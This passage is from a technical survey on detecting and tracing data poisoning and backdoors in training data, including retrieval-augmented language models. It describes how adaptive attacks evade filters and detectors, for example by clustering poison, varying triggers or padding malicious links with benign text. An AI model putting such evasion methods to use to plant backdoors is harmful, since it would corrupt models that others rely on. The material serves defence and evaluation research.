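Many real groups will be less clear. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Data Poisoning Detection* lists the difficulty of telling poisoned samples from merely unusual ones as a limitation of the technique. A defender who can't decide can quarantine a group by leaving it out of this training run and storing it separately with its records. The defender can also down-weight the group, multiplying its loss by a number below 1 so that it has less influence. Down-weighting suits samples with doubtful labels but is riskier with a suspected backdoor, since a few hundred samples may be enough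 to plant one and reduced influence may not stop it.

A natural trigger calls for adding data rather than deleting it. Adding correctly labelled photographs of dogs and people with tennis balls would be a better way to teach the model that a ball doesn't determine the label. Deleting every tennis ball from ImageNet would remove the class along with the trigger.

### Tracing a failure back to its cause

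Sometimes no detector flags the poison, and the defender learns of it only when the finished model does something wrong. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from such a failure and work backwards by eliminating innocent data:

1. Cluster the training samples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. Make the model forget one cluster, using a method that is much faster than retraining.
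3. If the model makes the same mistake just as readily, the cluster didn't cause it, so set that cluster aside.
4. Cluster the remaining samples again and repeat until only the responsible ones are left.

Testing whole clusters avoids the trouble that influence functions have with poisoned samples that can stand in for one another.

Across all the attacks tested, Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%. Few detectors that search a whole dataset for rare poison come close to that precision, but tracing is an easier task because it starts from a known mistake. Someone has to notice that mistake first, and the developer must have kept the training data. Tracing also doesn't prove intent. If the model called a dog a tennis ball, the search could lead back to genuine photographs of tennis balls, and the defender would need provenance records to tell that case from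 an attack.

The same approach works for language models that look up texts in a database before they answer. The method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) starts from a question that received a wrong answer. It retrieves the texts most relevant to the question, identifies the poisoned ones and retrieves again, until the top results contain no poisoned texts. Checking every text in the database instead would take too much computation and could flag more innocent texts.

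### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards agency's catalogue of attacks and defences, recommends filtering training data but warns that filters work less well against stealthy backdoors than against attacks that control a large share of the data. It calls attacks on chosen inputs "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs. To reduce the risk, it suggests access controls, data checks and records that attest to a dataset's source and that it hasn't been altered. It also repeats the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues and presents *Poison Forensics* as an extra defence for when filters fail.

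The guidance from NSA and its partners is more practical. It asks organisations to:

- run anomaly detection before training and remove malicious or suspicious samples
- clean the data again before every training or fine-tuning run
- record every change in a signed log that nobody can edit afterwards
- check the database's certificate at the start of each run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails

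Some of this advice conflicts. NSA tells developers to remove suspicious samples but also to keep their data representative, and a filter that deletes whatever looks unusual makes the second goal harder. NSA also advises against storing suspicious data, yet investigators need those samples to trace an attack. Keeping them in a quarantine store that no training run can read would be a reasonable compromise.

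If there are only a few poisoned samples, the guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber them. This may not work against backdoors, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data.

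## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Most attacks described so far were not designed to evade the detector under test. A real attacker can read the paper on a detector, run its code on their own poison and change the poison until it passes. High recall on published attacks shows only that the detector finds poison that was not made to evade it. That recall may also be too high, because the detector's designers chose the layer, threshold and other settings while working with those same attacks.

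A fair test includes:

- several types of attack, both simple and stealthy, each at several poisoning rates
- settings that the researchers fix in advance, since a defender can't tune a detector to an unknown attack
- a dataset with no poison, to measure how much clean data the detector discards for nothing
- retraining after removal, to find out whether the attack still works
- an adaptive attack, whose designer knows the detector and its threshold

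Removing data can weaken an attack regardless of which samples are removed, so retraining experiments need a control. When Yang and colleagues removed the samples that SCR flagged on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after retraining was 0.5%. It was 94% when they removed the same number of random samples from each class, so the benefit came from SCR's choice of samples.

### Bounds on the damage under a filter

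Failed attacks can't prove that a filter is safe, because someone may think of a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead estimated the most harm an attacker could do when trying to lower a model's overall accuracy. In their setup, the defender discards every sample outside a permitted region, such as a sphere around the centre of each class, and trains a simple classifier on the rest.

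Suppose the attacker plants ε samples for every clean one. For any parameters θ, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most about

(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any permitted sample)

Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and planted samples together, so the trained model's total loss can't exceed the total loss at any θ. The trained model's loss on the clean samples alone can't exceed its total loss, so the total loss at θ is an upper bound on it too. The defender can therefore try many values of θ and keep the lowest bound.

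For example, suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any permitted sample. If the attacker plants 30 samples for every 100 clean ones, the bound is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. If the filter instead permits samples with a loss of up to 5, planting 3 per 100 raises the bound to 0.03 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.18.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter given the true centre of each class. On two image datasets, handwritten 1s and 7s and photos of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30 planted samples per 100 clean ones. The upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, however, 3 planted samples per 100 raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion, which gave the attacker far more ways to construct samples the filter would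 accept.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from the suspect data. With up to 5 planted samples per 100, the image datasets were still safe. With 30 per 100, the error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%, because the planted samples moved the centres and the permitted region moved with them.

The bounds assume that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data and that the filter removes little useful clean data. They also require a convex loss function, which rules out deep networks, and the defender needs clean data to compute them. They are therefore useful for comparing filters on known datasets, but they can't certify a model already trained on suspect data. They don't cover backdoors either, because backdoors leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

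### Poison that passes common filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to pass five common filters. The filters scored samples by:

- distance from the centre of their class
- distance from that centre along the line between the two classes
- training loss
- distance from the main directions of the data
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

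Each filter removed 5% of every class. These filters stopped every older attack the researchers tried, so a test on those attacks alone would have made the filters look effective.

The new attacks coordinate the poisoned samples, placing them close together so that each has near neighbours and the neighbour score doesn't flag it. A few per cent of poison barely moves a class centre, so the attacker can also predict which region a centre-based filter will accept and keep the samples inside it. The attacker can avoid high losses on the poisoned samples by choosing ones that the poisoned model will fit well. With 3% poison, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

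As the earlier bounds suggested, the damage depended on the dataset. One of the new attacks raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but hardly changed the error on digits. Against that attack, the neighbour and main-direction filters added almost nothing to the protection the other three provided. Without a limit on the distance from the class centre, the attacker could change the model at will.

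Koh and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with access to the clean training data, the test data and the training method. They also tested only linear classifiers, and some of the planted texts might look odd to a human reader. Better filters, such as SEVER, can limit the damage.

Outlier filters are also weak against clean-label attacks on deep networks. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), an outlier filter removed 500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 248 were poisoned on average, compared with 200 if the images had been chosen at random.

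### Backdoors without a separate cluster

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE all rely on poisoned samples forming a separate group in the model's representations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor must produce such a group. They suggest two reasons why it usually does. The model may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs the rest of the image, or it may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the normal task.

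Their attacks weaken both effects. Some images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, like the cover images in targeted contamination, so the model has to combine the trigger with the image's ordinary content. The trigger also varies between images, which scatters their representations. Earlier attempts to hide the group mostly required control of the training process, whereas these attacks only change the data. The attacks got past detectors that rely on separation and still had a high success rate. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* cites this result in its argument that every detector relies on an assumption, which an attacker can try to violate.

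Some detectors work much better against these attacks. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, one of the attacks poisoned 1% or less of each of three image datasets. SCR found 98.6–99.8% of the poisoned images. AGPD, which uses activation gradients, found 94–98%, but it also flagged 33% of the clean images on Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE found 83% on CIFAR-10, 56% on Tiny ImageNet and 17% on CIFAR-100.

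*TED-LaST* (2025) describes a detector built to withstand adaptive attacks. Against two attacks by Qi and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign photographs, its precision was at least 94.0% and its F1 score at least 92.9%. The detector used 200 clean samples per class, and each test contained 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean samples. If the two lowest scores came from the same test, recall was about 92% and the false positive rate about 6%. If 1% of the samples were poisoned, the same rates would give a precision of about 14%.

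Qi and colleagues aimed their attacks at older detectors. Those attacks weren't tailored to detectors designed afterwards, so the designers of a new detector still need to test it against an attacker who has studied it. *TED-LaST* partly does this by adding its own stronger adaptive attack.

### What newer papers tested

*GradSentry* tests its filter for language-model training data against an attacker who knows the score, the threshold rule and the layer that supplies the gradients. The attacker surrounds the malicious text with ordinary, relevant text so that poisoned samples resemble complicated clean ones. Recall stayed at 100% in all eight tests, on four datasets, and no attack worked after filtering. The F1 scores were almost the same as in the main experiments.

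This attacker had to keep the original trigger and invitation to click a malicious link. *GradSentry* explains that the link dominates the gradient whatever text surrounds it, so an attacker with full knowledge would probably want to change that part of the sample. The attacker also didn't optimise the poison directly against the score. That would be difficult because text consists of separate words and the attacker would have to work backwards through the gradient and its decomposition. The paper leaves such an attack for future work and limits its claim of robustness to the attack it tested.

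*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* tested two adaptive attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%. One made the trigger fainter and hid parts of it, and the other mixed features of different classes to lower CLIP's confidence that a label was wrong. Against the first, the detector missed many samples with weak triggers and caught most of those with strong ones. The triggers in the missed samples may be too weak to plant a backdoor, but a defender would have to retrain the model to check.

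Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard around the attacker's need for poisoned image-caption pairs to reinforce one another, since a small number of them can't change a model otherwise. This reinforcement may leave repeated phrases or captions that don't suit similar images. Across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones, but it failed against some adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they predict a link between an attack's strength and these signs but can't guarantee it.

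An attack can succeed even when the defender has the advantage in knowledge, as Phantom Transfer did.

### Why the same detector gets different scores

SPECTRE removed almost all the poison in its designers' tests but did much worse in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, even though they gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples. One likely reason is the share of poison within the target class. Against an attack that blended a faint image into 1% of the training pictures, SPECTRE found 99.8% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 20.2% on CIFAR-100. The 500 poisoned images made up about 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10 but about half on CIFAR-100, where classes are a tenth of the size. SPECTRE estimates what clean data look like from the majority of a class, and the CIFAR-100 target class had no clear clean majority.

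Two independent comparisons can also give different results. *RPP* (2026), which proposes another detector, tested Confusion Training on several of the attacks that Yang and colleagues used. The table shows Confusion Training's recall.

| Attack | *RPP* | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 94% | 95% |
| Faint blended image | 95% | 100% |
| Separate trigger for each image | 95% | 98% |
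| Slight warping | 93% | 97% |
| Blended attack by Qi and colleagues | 87% | 0% |

The results are close except on the adaptive attack. Yang and colleagues report an average score of zero over ten runs, so Confusion Training found no poison in any of them, though it still flagged 5.6% of the clean images. On the same attack, it found 99% of the poison on CIFAR-100 and 85% on Tiny ImageNet. The number of clean samples may have contributed, since Yang and colleagues supplied 30 per class, which gave the detector ten times as many on CIFAR-100. Different poisoning rates or training settings could also explain the gap between the two papers.

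The adaptive attack may have been weaker in one of the comparisons. In *RPP*, spectral signatures detected 84% of the attack's poisoned samples and activation clustering detected 88%, although Qi and colleagues had designed the attack to evade these methods. A team that rebuilds an adaptive attack should therefore check that it still gets past the detectors it was designed to evade before using it to test a new one.

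### How narrowly researchers test defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences. The review includes both detectors of poisoned samples and methods that inspect or repair trained models.

Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet. Most attacks in the tests used wrong labels and visible triggers, and the newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. Few papers reported running time, and many didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

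Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own and found that results varied greatly between datasets. With Meta-Sift, which selects clean samples, models were only about 12% accurate on CIFAR-100, even when the data contained no poison. On ImageNet they were about 71% accurate, and hardly any attacks worked. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which probably made some defences look worse than they could be.

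Across ten runs of a basic sticker attack, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. With one defence, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-100. A detector that stops an advanced attack won't necessarily stop a simple one, so researchers need to test against both.

### Easy and hard targets

Some inputs are much easier to attack than others, which also complicates testing against clean-label attacks on single inputs. Xu and colleagues predicted an input's vulnerability without running any attack, by repeatedly training models on clean data and recording how often they classified the input correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on inputs that the models often misclassified, but as little as 47% of the time on inputs that they almost always classified correctly, depending on which wrong class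 the attacker wanted.

The choice of inputs can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is. If an attack would have failed anyway, its failure after filtering is not evidence that the filter works. An average can also hide which inputs remain exposed. Of the 900 attacks that Xu and colleagues ran, 59% succeeded in every trial. A filter that stopped all the others but none of these would lower the average success rate from 79% to 59%, which could look like modest protection for every input even though the most vulnerable ones had none. Researchers should report results for easy and hard targets separately, and compare the same inputs with and without the filter.

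### A checklist for reading a detection claim

1. Did anyone design an attack against this particular detector? Check whether the attacker could change the part of the sample that gives it a high score, and whether they optimised the poison directly against that score.
2. What was the worst result? An average recall of 95% can include an attack that the detector missed completely.
3. How much of the target class was poisoned? The share of the whole dataset can be misleading when classes are small.
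4. What did the researchers tell the detector? A real defender won't know the target class or the number of poisoned samples, and may not have hundreds of verified clean ones.
5. Did the researchers use the same settings throughout, and did they put as much effort into tuning the rival detectors as their own?
6. What would the precision be at the poisoning rate you expect? Recalculate it from the recall and the false positive rate, especially if half the test samples were poisoned.
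7. How many samples did the detector remove from a dataset with no poison, and did any class or source lose more than the rest?
8. Did the attack still work after retraining? Compare the result with no filter and with random removal of the same number of samples.
9. How much did the results vary between runs and between targets?
10. Has another team tested the detector on data like yours? If its results differ, compare the poisoning rates, clean samples and settings before deciding which to believe.
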